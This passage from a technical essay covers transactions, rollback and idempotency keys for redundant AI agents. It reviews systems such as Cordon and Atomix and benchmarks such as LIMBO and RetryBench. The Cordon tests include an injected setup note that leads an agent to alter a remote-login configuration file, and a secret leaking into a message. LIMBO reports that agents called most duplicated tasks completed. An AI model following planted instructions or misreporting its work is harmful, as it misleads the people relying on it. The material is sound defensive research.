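3. The renaming is atomic, meaning that it happens completely or not at all, so no half-written file ever appears under the final name.
4. If the other copy also finishes, it asks for the same final name. There is still only one file, and all its data comes from one copy.

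When a machine finishes a map task, it reports the location of its temporary files to the master, which ignores the report if the task is already complete.

Dean and Ghemawat measured the gain from backup copies by sorting about a terabyte of data on roughly 1,700 machines. The job took 891 seconds with the copies and 1,283 seconds, 44 percent longer, without them. Most of the delay came from five reduce tasks that were still running after 960 seconds and needed another 300.

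Running extra copies of a MapReduce task makes the job faster but doesn't make its answer more reliable. Most MapReduce tasks give the same output whenever they get the same input, so it doesn't matter which copy finishes first. But three agents given the same task would produce three different orders or emails, and the delegator would have to compare them before letting one take effect.

When two runs of the same map task produce different outputs, MapReduce can mix them, because one reduce task may read the original's output while another reads the backup's. Similarly, if an agent booked a flight from one replica's research and a hotel from another's, the result could be a trip that no replica proposed, which can also happen when each part is voted on separately. To avoid this, the delegator has to choose one replica's research before any later step uses it.

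The guarantee covers only the output files that MapReduce manages. Programmers whose tasks wrote extra files had to make those side effects atomic and safe to repeat themselves. They usually did this in the same way, by writing to a temporary file and then renaming it. MapReduce could not commit several files from one task together, though Dean and Ghemawat write that this had never been a problem in practice.

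MapReduce also lets tasks keep counts, such as the number of German documents found. Two copies of a task would count the same documents twice, so the master discards the duplicate count, which it can do because every count passes through it. If a task sent an email about each German document, the emails would not pass through the master, and a backup copy would send them again.

### Cash that a machine has already paid out

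Database engineers had described this limit long before. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, defined a transaction as a correct change of state that happens completely or not at all and survives later failures. Course slides from Virginia Tech on *The Transaction Concept* list three kinds of action:

- unprotected actions, such as writing a temporary file, which nobody needs to undo;
- protected actions, such as changing a database record, which the system can undo and must undo if the transaction fails;
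- real actions, such as paying out cash, which the system can't undo.

According to one reader's summary, Gray's rule is to perform real actions only after the transaction has committed. The device should also record that it has done the action and ignore any command to repeat it.

A cash withdrawal shows why both parts of the rule are necessary. If the machine pays out €100 and the bank's computer then crashes and restores its earlier records, the customer has both the cash and the full balance. The bank should therefore commit the €100 deduction first. But if the computer crashes after the deduction and before the payout, the customer has lost €100 and received no cash, so the computer has to resend the payout command when it restarts. If the machine had already paid, it has to detect the repeated command and not pay again.

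Researchers who study crash recovery call this the output commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) divides recovery methods into those that only save the program's state from time to time and those that also log unpredictable events so that the program can replay them. Both kinds can restore a computer's memory but cannot retrieve the cash. So before a system releases any output, it has to make sure that no later recovery will take it back to a point before that output.

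A bank's computer rolls back a transaction when something goes wrong, which should be rare. In redundant execution, a delegator with three replicas abandons two of them every time, even if all three did good work. It can't safely let a replica send an email until it has decided to keep that replica.

### What Cordon records and holds back

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. The Cordon software sits between an agent and its tools. It groups everything the agent does for one task into a "semantic transaction" and releases external effects only after checking the task as a whole.

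Their main example is an agent that investigates a website outage. It reads the application logs, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the fault and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Each step is reasonable, but the logs contain a secret key, which may end up in the message through the summary. The table shows what the transaction contains.

| Part of the transaction | In the outage example |
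|---|---|
| Scope and requested operations | The task of diagnosing the outage, and each tool call made for it |
| Material the agent read | The application logs |
| Results and the links between them | The summary, linked to the logs and to the Slack message |
| Local writes and deletions | The note on how to fix the fault |
| External effects | The Slack message, still unsent |
| Authority | Permission to post in that channel, and any approval still needed |
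| Status | Active, validating, committed, aborted or compensated |

**Local changes.** When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon applies the change to a separate version of the workspace, called the shadow state. The agent sees its own edits when it reads the file again, but nobody else does. To run a command, Cordon copies the working folder, adds the agent's earlier edits, runs the command on the copy and records which files changed. If the transaction commits, Cordon moves the approved changes into the real workspace, and if it aborts, Cordon discards the shadow state. Copying makes commands slower to start in large workspaces.

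The Slack message is an external effect, so it goes into an outbox. Its entry there records the destination, the content, the results it came from, the status of any approval and an idempotency key.

**Checks before release.** Chen and colleagues give the condition for a commit as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

A transaction T may commit only if it is valid under the current constraints C, its external effects E are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo its writes W and deletions D. The constraints consist of what the user wants, what the agent has permission to do and the system's policy. To judge validity, Cordon checks, among other things, that:

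- no chain of results leads from a secret to a destination that may not receive it;
- untrusted material, such as an unknown web page, has not led to a sensitive change without approval;
- the record includes every operation with a side effect;
- each human approval applies to this particular action, destination and period.

In the outage example, the links from the logs to the summary and from the summary to the message are enough to stop the message, even if the summary does not reproduce the key exactly.

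Cordon then promotes the local changes and sends the approved messages. If it crashes after sending a message, it resends that message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, it leaves the case for review or compensation. This avoids a duplicate, but the required effect may not have happened.

Cordon's rules don't compare transactions with one another. If three replicas each staged a valid order for a laptop in its own transaction, all three orders could pass the checks. To prevent this, a delegator would have to add a rule that only one transaction per task may commit. Chen and colleagues studied single agents, so they had no reason to include such a rule.

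### How well Cordon did in tests

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 tasks in which an agent could do something harmful, combining nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of harm, such as changing a sensitive file, leaking a secret or deleting many files. For comparison, they built imitations of the existing defences, including prompt-level guards and output filters.

| Protection | Stopped before commit | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
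|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Imitations of existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Staging can reveal effects that are not apparent from the request. In one case, a setup note led the agent to run an ordinary-looking helper command, which appended data to a configuration file for remote logins. A defence that inspected only the request treated the command as harmless. Cordon ran it on a copy, detected the changed file and blocked the change.

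The perfect score should be read with some caution. The researchers designed both the tasks and the system, and they note that Cordon's rules also define what counts as a violation in such tests. All the runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, inside one commercial agent program. The results are good evidence that a check can catch more when it covers the whole task before any effects are released, but they don't show how often Cordon would miss a harmful action in ordinary use.

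The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when someone approved every risky action and 23.6 seconds when Cordon rejected them. Cordon reduced the amount of text the model processed by about a quarter, mainly because it ended some harmful runs early. Ordinary use is unlikely to bring that saving, since most ordinary tasks have no harmful run to end. Cordon did not noticeably reduce success on harmless tasks. The success rate was 90.0 percent with it and 87.5 percent without it on customer-service tasks, and 100 percent either way on command-line tasks.

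The rollback test is more relevant to abandoned replicas. The researchers scripted five failures in an agent's work and ran 15 trials. Cordon undid the changes in a median of about four milliseconds and left no differences. The work could continue in all 15 trials. The ordinary restore command in Git, the version-control program most programmers use, left a median of 73 differences because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking, and the work could not continue in any trial. A more thorough clean-up succeeded in 12 of 15 trials but didn't restore a changed file permission. A delegator who uses Git to clear away a losing replica may therefore leave parts of its work in the folder. Deleting a whole virtual machine would avoid this.

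### What happens to a losing branch

*Atomix* handles competing runs by giving each alternative plan, or branch, its own transaction. A controller commits the branch it prefers and aborts the others. Atomix also makes a transaction wait until earlier work on the same booking or file has finished, and aborts the transaction if something it read has since changed.

Cordon puts all external effects in the outbox, whereas Atomix holds back only those it can't reverse, such as emails, and carries out reversible ones immediately. If three branches each reserve a room at a hotel, the hotel receives three real reservations, and Atomix cancels two after the controller has chosen a branch. This lets each branch get a real confirmation and continue planning.

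In tests with groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, Atomix sent no emails from losing branches. A system that relied on compensation let every losing branch send its email, so 200 trials with 16 branches produced 3,000 unwanted emails. These were controlled tests of the software and did not use competing vendors' agents.

A second experiment used a real mail and web-request receiver and 500 messages that should not be sent. Some belonged to losing branches, while others followed a failed tool call, a timeout, outdated information or a veto just before commit. Atomix sent none of them, the compensation system sent 400, and the system with no protection sent all 500. In a parallel test, Atomix sent all 500 valid messages.

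Those results depend on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately labelled an irreversible message as reversible, 300 of the 500 messages went out. Atomix also can't make two irreversible effects happen together. If the chosen branch has to send an email and make a bank transfer, Atomix does one after the other, and the transfer may fail after the email has announced it.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, propose a broader framework that also covers the agent's memory. Their agent works in cycles of exploring, acting and checking. If a cycle fails its check, the software discards the attempt's files and removes the attempt from the agent's memory before the agent tries again. They suggest giving each competing agent its own isolated environment and keeping the most promising result.

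Their system scored 74.6 percent on 104 data-analysis tasks, while Claude Code scored 64.0 percent with the same underlying model. In one group of tasks, their system's score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 percent when failed attempts could affect the workspace and memory. This supports discarding failed work, but the tasks didn't involve sending or buying anything. The framework requires rollback or compensation for external actions where possible, but they didn't test either.

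The table shows what each design would do with a run that the delegator abandons. For Cordon, that means aborting the run's transaction.

| System | Files the run edited | A hotel it reserved | An email it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | Deletes the shadow version | Never places the reservation | Never sends it |
| Atomix | Discards or restores the edits | Places the reservation, then cancels it | Never sends it |
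| Agentic Transaction | Discards the isolated workspace | Proposes rollback or compensation, untested | Proposes holding or compensating for it, untested |

Vendor agents can also be misled by their memory of a losing attempt. Suppose a vendor's agent calls a tool to order a laptop and is told that the order is queued, but the delegator then chooses another vendor's order. If someone later asks the losing agent about the laptop, it may say that it has ordered one, or offer to find out why it hasn't arrived. The delegator can't delete the attempt from the vendor's memory, so it should report the final outcome to every vendor, as Atomix does with its agent.

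### Only writes that pass through the layer

All three systems ran agents inside software that the researchers controlled. Cordon replaces the function that an agent program uses to call its tools, so connecting it to another program means changing that program. A delegator can't change the program of an agent that runs on a vendor's servers. If the vendor's agent opens its own browser and submits an order, the order goes straight to the shop without passing through the delegator's outbox.

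The delegator can instead supply the tools, giving each vendor's agent `place_order` and `send_email` tools that look normal but write to a separate outbox for each replica. As with a vote on proposals, only the executor has the passwords and card numbers. The delegator compares the outboxes, has the executor carry out the actions in one, and deletes the others.

Withholding passwords doesn't stop every side effect. An agent with a browser can fill in a supplier's contact form without logging in, and a vendor may give its agent an email address of its own. Three replicas could each ask the same supplier for a quote. To prevent this, the delegator would have to run the agents behind a network filter or get the vendors to turn off those abilities. *Atomix* and Chen and colleagues both limit their guarantees to actions that pass through their software.

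Cordon's check for secrets would also be weaker with a vendor's agent, because the delegator sees which files it gave the agent and which tool calls came back, but not how the agent used the files to produce those calls. To be safe, the delegator would have to assume that every outgoing message may contain anything the agent has read. That would stop many harmless messages. For example, an agent that had read one confidential price list could no longer email a supplier without approval.

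### When the next step needs a real reply

Suppose the task is to order a laptop, enter the shop's order number in a finance form and tell the employee when the laptop will arrive. The order number doesn't exist while the order is still in an outbox. Atomix returns a message that a held-back action is queued, which is accurate but doesn't provide the number needed for the form.

A placeholder can solve part of this. The agent writes "order number from step 1" in the form, and the executor inserts the real number after placing the order. This works if the agent only has to copy the reply, but not if it has to make a decision based on it. For example, the instructions may be to try another shop if delivery would take more than a week. If only the confirmation gives the delivery date, the agent can't know which shop to use.

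The delegator could make its choice at that point. All the replicas stop, and the delegator compares their orders. The executor places one and passes the shop's reply to every replica, so they all continue from the same real order. The delegator has to wait for the slowest replica at every stop, and two of the three replicas have to continue with an order they didn't propose. In a negotiation, where each message depends on the last reply, the replicas would have to stop after nearly every message.

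An agent may also check whether its action worked. If it opens the sent-mail folder after "sending" a message and finds nothing, it may try again and put a second copy in the outbox. Cordon's shadow state avoids this for files because the agent can read its own changes. For email, the delegator would have to make staged messages appear in the agent's view of the folder. Either way, the delegator should check an outbox for duplicates before releasing it.

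The other option is to let each replica act for real, as Atomix does with reservations, and reverse the losers' actions afterwards.

### Compensation as the fallback

Compensation comes from *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. It proposed splitting a long transaction into steps that commit one at a time, each paired with an action that offsets it. If a trip requires booking a flight, a hotel and a car, and the car booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. *GoEX*, a 2024 paper by Patil and colleagues, applied similar ideas to language models. According to *Atomix*, *GoEX* discusses undoing an action and confining the damage where the tool makes this possible.

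How much a compensation restores depends on what people outside the system have done in the meantime.

| Original effect | Compensation | What it restores | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email giving the wrong meeting time | A correction | The recipient has the right time | The recipient may have already cancelled other plans or forwarded the message |
| A second charge for one laptop | A refund | The money, usually after some days | Payments that failed while the money was missing, and any loss on currency exchange |
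| A surplus hotel booking | A cancellation | The room becomes available again | The cancellation fee, and a guest who went elsewhere because the hotel was full |

The delegator may also cancel the wrong booking. Booking again will cost more if the price has risen, and the hotel may have no rooms left.

Redundant execution makes compensation a regular expense. Suppose three agents each book a hotel, each has an independent 90 percent chance of picking a suitable one, and the delegator gets a suitable hotel whenever at least two agents picked one. As with the vote on a computation, the chance of a good result rises from 90 to 97.2 percent. If cancelling a booking costs €20, the delegator pays €40 per trip to cancel the two surplus bookings. Leaving aside the agents' own fees, the redundancy is worth paying for only if an unsuitable hotel costs the delegator more than €40 / 0.072, or about €556.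 For most trips it would be cheaper to have the agents propose hotels and then book only one.

The *Atomix* experiments also included 600 trials in which the researchers made compensations fail at a rate of 30 percent. Unwanted effects remained in 43 trials, and Atomix correctly reported all 43, so a person could deal with them. In another 600 trials with that reporting turned off, the system wrongly labeled 36 as clean.

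## Writes that are safe to repeat: the LIMBO experiments

Even with a single executor, the office may get two laptops if the shop doesn't reply to the order and the executor sends it again. If the executor gives up instead, the office may get none.

This is the lost-reply problem, and it affects ordinary programs as well as AI agents. When the executor stops waiting, one of three things may be true:

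- The shop never acted on the order.
- The shop placed the order, but its reply got lost.
- The order is still on its way or in a queue, and the shop will place it later.

The executor gets the same timeout in all three cases. An error message can be just as ambiguous. In its guide *Advanced error handling*, the payment company Stripe tells programmers to treat a general server error (code 500) as indeterminate, because the operation may still have had side effects.

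An executor that never retries places the order at most once, and one that retries until it gets a confirmation places it at least once. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* calls either guarantee relatively simple. To place the order exactly once, the executor has to find out what happened to the first attempt, or the shop has to recognise the repeat and ignore it.

### Six services and a ledger

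Li, a researcher at Microsoft, built the LIMBO benchmark in 2026 to measure how well agents handle this problem. It simulates six services, for social media, billing, support tickets, email, databases and software deployment. Only the billing service and one of the social platforms accept idempotency keys. An agent can usually read back what it has written, but one social platform has no listing and some listings are out of date. The Sent folder, for example, can be two minutes behind.

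The tasks come from twelve templates. In one, the agent announces a software release on two platforms, opens a ticket and emails a summary. In another, it bills two or three customers for an invoice. Each instruction ends with a request that every action happen exactly once. The agent can wait or ask a simulated operator, who answers truthfully after 15 simulated minutes.

LIMBO then makes one of the agent's writes go wrong. These are six of its twelve fault modes:

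| Fault | What the agent sees | What happens at the service |
|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Timeout | Nothing |
| Lost reply | Timeout | The write takes effect |
| Delayed request | Timeout | The write takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it |
| Misleading error | Error 500 | The write takes effect |
| Partial batch | Timeout | The first half of the batch takes effect |
| Double delivery | Success | The write takes effect twice |

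Another mode delays the request by 40 seconds to two hours, and another returns error 500 for a write that didn't happen. The other four are plain failures, such as a rate limit, in which the service does nothing.

The timeout messages are byte-for-byte identical, so the agent can't tell from them whether the write took effect. Li also checked the agents' behaviour for signs of a leak. In pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the write had taken effect, the agent's first action after the timeout matched 87 percent of the time. Two runs of the same episode matched no more often than that.

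A program grades each episode using a ledger of everything the services did, including effects the agent later undid, such as a refunded double charge. The study covers 25,930 episodes and nine models from five companies, and every model was given the same tasks with the same faults.

### Why checking first can fail

After a timeout, an agent can read back the account and retry only if the write is missing. This works if the request or the reply was lost and the listing is up to date, but it fails if the request was only delayed and arrives after the check.

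In the following timeline, the executor stops waiting for a reply after 30 seconds, and the shop acts on the first request after 90 seconds.

| Seconds | Without a key | With the same key both times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The executor sends the order | The executor sends the order with key K |
| 30 | The executor stops waiting | The executor stops waiting |
| 35 | The account shows no order | The account shows no order |
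| 40 | The executor sends the order again, and the shop places it | The executor sends the order again with K, and the shop places it and records K |
| 90 | The first request gets through, and the shop places another order | The first request gets through, and the shop finds K and returns the existing order |
| Result | Two laptops | One laptop |

The left-hand column closely matches one of LIMBO's episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 published a release announcement on the simulated LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find its own and published again. The first post appeared 90 seconds after the agent sent it, and the agent reported the task as completed. In another episode with the same fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator, and the announcement appeared only once.

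Li proves that no amount of checking solves this in general. The proof compares two situations, one in which the request got lost and one in which it is late:

1. Take any agent that decides only on the basis of what it observes, and that always completes the task within some time T after the timeout if the request got lost.
2. When the request got lost, the only way to complete the task is to send it again. The agent must therefore do so by time T.
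3. Now suppose the request is late by more than T + λ, where λ is how far the listing lags behind. Up to the moment of the retry, the agent sees exactly what it saw before, a timeout and then a listing without the write.
4. Since it sees the same things, it does the same thing and retries.
5. The late request then takes effect too, which makes a duplicate.

If the agent always finishes within ten minutes and the listing lags by two minutes, any request that is more than twelve minutes late will cause a duplicate. An agent that waits longer can tolerate a longer delay, but a long enough delay will still cause a duplicate. This is also true of a more intelligent model, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent reasons.

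Two solutions don't require changing the service. If the service guarantees that a request takes effect within a time Δ or not at all, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check whether it took effect. According to Li, few services document such a limit, and none of the tools in LIMBO do. The other solution is to stop requiring the agent to always complete the task, and let it ask a person or report that it doesn't know the outcome.

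### Why reusing one key works

An idempotency key moves the decision to the service, which receives both requests. Li's second proposition is that an agent gets exactly one effect if it keeps sending the request with the same key until it receives a confirmation. Every copy has that key, including a late original or one that the network delivers twice, so the service carries out at most one. Because the agent keeps trying until the service confirms, the service carries out at least one.

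The service must carry out the operation for each key at most once, return the original outcome if it receives the key again, and resume an interrupted batch from where it stopped.

Stripe comes close to this for payments. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the older version of its interface saves the reply to the first request with a given key and returns that reply to any repeat. If the repeat has different parameters, such as a different amount, Stripe rejects it. If the first request is still running, Stripe may return a "409 Conflict" error. The program should then wait and try again with the same key, because a new key can start a second payment.

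If the first request ended in error 500, every retry with that key returns the same saved error, even if the charge went through. The key still prevents a duplicate charge, but the agent could keep retrying without learning whether the charge succeeded. Stripe advises looking up the payment instead. The newer version of its interface tries to finish failed work when it receives a retry, and returns an updated reply.

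Keys also expire, and a service may then treat an old key as new. Stripe's older interface keeps keys for at least 24 hours, and its newer one has a 30-day window. The billing company Chargebee has a window of only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. Suppose the executor retries successfully after one minute, but the original request gets through 45 minutes later. If the key has expired by then, the service could carry out the order again. Li's proposition therefore holds only if the service keeps keys for longer than a request can be delayed.

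### How often agents duplicated a write

The main experiment ran each model in simple software that passed its tool calls to LIMBO. Li groups the models into six frontier models and two weaker ones, and leaves GPT-4.1 out of the averages because it didn't complete all the episodes.

| Fault | Six frontier models, episodes with a duplicate (percent) | Two weaker models (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 0.5 | 18 |
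| Misleading error | 8 | 47 |
| Delayed request | 56 | About 70 |
| Double delivery | 74 | 75 |

The frontier models almost never repeated a write after a lost reply, because they usually checked before retrying. Checking first did not work when the request was delayed. Results for delayed requests ranged from 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 percent for Grok 4.7. Agents that never resent the write almost always avoided a duplicate.

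Double delivery affected all eight models about equally. The agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check anything. The only defence is a key sent with the first request.

Some agents did wait before retrying, but they counted the wait from the timeout instead of from when the request took effect. Suppose an agent sends an email and gets a timeout after 30 seconds. It knows that the Sent folder can be two minutes behind, so it waits two minutes and checks the folder at the 150-second mark. But the email went out at 90 seconds and won't appear until 210, so the agent finds nothing and sends another. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying a delayed request made a duplicate, and nearly all of them were using a listing that lagged.

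An out-of-date listing can be worse than none. When a write accepted no key but the agent could check for it in a listing, frontier models duplicated it in 28 to 31 percent of the episodes where a fault had hidden a completed or late write. The rate was 13 percent on the platform without a listing, where the agents couldn't check and so asked the operator in 87 percent of episodes. An executor that can also ask an operator could do so when the write is missing from a listing that may be out of date.

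For delayed requests and double delivery, which checking can't resolve, the services' rules accounted for 81 percent of the variation that Li's analysis explained, and the choice of model for 8 percent. For faults that an immediate check can resolve, the rules accounted for 30 percent and the model for 53 percent. A delegator may gain little by using a better agent if the service doesn't accept keys.

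The agents' own reports were a poor guide to whether a write had been duplicated. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of them, and in 80 percent it also listed no action as uncertain. A delegator who can see only a vendor's report would have no reason to look for a second charge. The executor should read the account back some time after the write and count the matching orders.

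LIMBO is a preprint, and its services are simulated, although their rules follow those of real ones. The twelve templates are a small sample, and real services won't have these faults in the same proportions, so the overall rates are weak evidence of how often duplicates happen in practice. In every episode, one agent was retrying its own request. If two vendors' agents each made up a key, they would send different keys, so the service would treat their orders as separate purchases. Li's first proposition doesn't depend on the simulation, and it applies to an executor as it does to any other program.

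### Adding keys, or waiting

To test keys directly, Li changed the simulated services so that every write that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted a key. The tool descriptions explained the new option, and the agents received no other help. The agents attached keys in 98 percent of episodes with a fault, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The table shows the results for each of the four models tested.

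| Fault | Original services, episodes with a duplicate (percent) | Keys accepted on every write (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 9 | 4 |
| Misleading error | 21 | 6 |
| Delayed request | 61 | 9 |
| Partial batch | 25 | 0 |
| Double delivery | 74 | 7 |

Another experiment compared keys with waiting. Software around the agent intercepted a retry, waited until a set time after the original request (plus the listing's lag), and checked again before letting the retry through. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which every required effect happened exactly once, and the average simulated time per episode.

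| Method | 90-second delay: success (percent) | Minutes | Delay of 40 seconds to two hours: success (percent) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides by itself | 39 | 2.9 | 34 | 2.8 |
| Wait one minute | 43 | 3.2 | 42 | 2.9 |
| Wait two minutes | 99 | 3.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait five minutes | 99 | 6.2 | 67 | 6.1 |
| Wait one hour | Not tested | Not tested | 84 | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write | 91 | 0.9 | 92 | 0.9 |

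With a fixed delay, a two-minute wait did better than keys. Waiting is a good solution if a service guarantees that requests never take longer than 90 seconds. When the delay varied, even an hour's wait did worse than keys, because 18 percent of the requests were more than an hour late. Li chose the distribution of delays, so the 84 percent figure has no particular significance for real services. But unless a service limits the delay, some requests may arrive after the agent has stopped waiting, however long it waits.

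### How a changed key lets a duplicate through

Keys didn't prevent every duplicate because agents didn't always use them correctly. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times and never created a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first request had no key, and 68 percent of these retries created a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries created a duplicate.

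If the retry uses a different key, the service treats the two requests as separate purchases, because it compares only the keys. In the timeline above, suppose the executor had sent K the first time and K-retry1 the second. At 40 seconds the shop would place an order and record K-retry1. At 90 seconds the first request would get through with K, which the shop has no record of, and the shop would place another order. Adding a key only to the retry also fails, because the first request has no key to compare.

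Programmers make the same mistake. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* says that most teams go wrong when they generate keys, and warns against using a timestamp or random identifier created during the retry. It recommends calculating the key from the workflow ID, task type and request content, so that a retry always produces the same key.

That advice suits ordinary programs better than language models. An agent may word an email slightly differently the second time, which would change a key calculated from the text. It is safer to create the key once, save it and send it with every attempt. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes this method. The key can be random because the program never has to calculate it again. The program should also save the approved text, since a service like Stripe rejects a repeated key if the content has changed.

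### A model can pick the wrong key

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether a model would reuse the original key when it could see another one. In each test, the model made a single decision after a request to create something, such as a software release, had timed out and a check had found nothing. The instructions gave the original key and said that the service would ignore a repeat with that key but not with any other. They also said that the check might be out of date and that the original request might still take effect. The model could retry with or without a key, wait, stop, or leave the matter unresolved.

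The correct choice was to retry with the original key. Liu and colleagues added one line mentioning a second, invalid key and varied only its description of that key. The results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, with 40 decisions per description.

| Description of the invalid key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the invalid key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 40 | 0 | 0 |
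| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

A single phrase therefore cut the number of correct decisions from 39 to 10. Three more phrasings of each kind gave a similar result. The model chose correctly in 27 of 120 decisions when the line called the invalid key something like "possible recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when the description was neutral. "Recovery key" sounds like an invitation to use the key, so the effect may be more than sensitivity to trivial wording, but the instructions had made clear that only the original key would work.

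Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose correctly in all 40 decisions with every description. The test ran with the models' extended reasoning turned off, and it used only four tasks and phrases that the researchers had picked. It doesn't show how often an agent would come across a stray key in practice. A stray key could turn up in an old log or an example, but the delegator can avoid the problem by having an ordinary program attach the key instead of the model.

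Under RetryBench's rule, a retry is justified only if the service guarantees that the request can't have a second effect, or if the evidence shows that the original attempt has ended, had no effect and can't have one later. A listing that doesn't include the write establishes neither condition. A retry with the wrong key might work if the original request got lost, but it still counts as unjustified because it would have made a duplicate in the other two cases.

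A good answer to one such question doesn't guarantee good behaviour over a whole task. In another test without keys, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved all 128 times. In LIMBO, where it could take many steps, it made a duplicate in 65 percent of the episodes with a delayed request. The tasks and settings differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Putting the check in software

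A model may not check whether a failed call took effect, but the software around it can. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and its tools. After an ambiguous failure, the wrapper checks whether the intended result already exists. It retries only if the result is missing, and it sends an idempotency key with each attempt.

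The experiment used one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate, based on 25 runs per figure.

| Frequency of faults | Welcome message, no wrapper (percent) | With wrapper (percent) | Invoice, no wrapper (percent) | With wrapper (percent) |
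|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Medium | 44 | 16 | 52 | 16 |
| High | 72 | 20 | 76 | 20 |

The comparison is biased in the wrapper's favour, because the instructions for the runs without it told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Many agents would do better by themselves. In LIMBO, a similar wrapper reduced duplicates for the weakest of four models from 40 to 35 percent of episodes but had no effect on the other three, which already checked.

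Mansoor and colleagues also tried a wrapper that checked but never retried. In a separate test on the welcome-message task, it completed the task in about 80 percent of runs and made duplicates in 20 percent. The full wrapper completed the task in 72 percent and made duplicates in 28 percent. The difference may be due to chance, but plausibly each retry creates another opportunity for a fault.

A wrapper can also make a good model less careful. Li tested one that told the model it would verify any retry before sending it. GPT-6 Sol consulted the operator on 12 percent of delayed requests without the wrapper, but on only 3 percent with it. The wrapper's check was no better than the model's own at detecting a late request, and duplicates rose from 50 to 71 percent. Li suggests that wrappers should attach keys silently, or tell the model that the outcome is unknown without promising to resolve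 it.

The worst option was software that retried automatically without notifying the model. Many programs that connect to online services do this by default. In LIMBO it reduced the share of episodes with exactly one of each effect from 72 to 50 percent, because every lost reply led to a duplicate before the model received any sign of a problem. Automatic retries are fine if each one carries the same key, and Stripe's own software can do this. But a delegator who writes an executor should check whether any of its components retry automatically, and turn off those retries for services that don't accept keys.

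### Designing actions that can be repeated

A few changes to how the executor phrases its requests can prevent many duplicates.

| Instead of | The executor can | Effect of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a laptop to the cart | Set the number of laptops in the cart to one | The cart still contains one |
| Adding a row for invoice 1043 | Add the row only if invoice 1043 doesn't have one | The database rejects the second row |
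| Changing a ticket's status to "closed" | Close the ticket only if it is now "open" | The service rejects the second change |
| Charging a card | Charge it with a key chosen in advance | The service returns the first charge |

In LIMBO, frontier models never duplicated a write that set a value. AWS warns against retrying actions that instead increase a counter. Even when a write sets a value, a repeat is harmless only if nobody has changed the value in between. Suppose the executor's request to set the delivery address to the main office is delayed, and someone changes the address to a branch office in the meantime. When the late request gets through, it replaces the branch office with the main office.

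**Making the write conditional** on the old value, as Kubernetes allows, also solves that problem, because the service rejects the late request once someone has chosen the branch. Databases offer similar conditions for new entries, such as adding a row only if none has the same invoice number. If the executor retries and the database replies that the row exists, the first attempt probably succeeded, and the executor should check the row instead of trying to create another. An agent that treats the reply as a failure might change the invoice number and create a duplicate that the condition doesn't block.

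**Each intended effect needs its own key.** The executor should create and save the key before the first attempt, so that it can find the key again after a crash. Two intentional laptop orders need different keys, even if they are otherwise identical. Including a reference number in the order also helps. Stripe recommends this for payments so that the program can match a payment it finds later with its own records.

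A key prevents duplicates only if the service checks it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) attached keys to every write in twelve simulated workflows in which the reply got lost. Three of the services honoured the keys and made no duplicates. Another three ignored the keys but overwrote the earlier value or rejected a second entry, which also prevented duplicates. Of the six services with no protection, five made a duplicate in every trial and one did so in 45 percent of trials. Across all twelve workflows, attaching keys reduced the duplicate rate only from 53 to 45 percent. The agents used two small Llama models, but a better model would not change whether a service checks the key.

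An executor that prevents duplicates must still find out whether the write happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, repeatedly crashed an agent's software just after a write had taken effect. The complete system kept a record of each action, used keys and checked the service after a restart. It made no duplicates in 200 tests that involved crashes or repeated requests, while each of three simpler versions made 117. Without the check after a restart, the system still made no duplicates, but it couldn't tell in any of 100 crashes whether the write had happened. The complete system handled only about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version, which would matter little to an executor that buys a few laptops a month.

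Some services, including many mail servers, offer neither keys nor conditions, so the executor has to risk either missing an action or repeating it. For a card payment, AWS recommends saving a note that the payment has started, making the payment and never retrying it. If the computer fails after saving the note but before contacting the bank, the payment isn't made, although a warning on the AWS page describes this method as running the step exactly once. Making a missing payment later is usually easier than recovering a duplicate, so after such a failure the executor should stop and have a person check with the bank.

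## One purchase given to three vendors' agents

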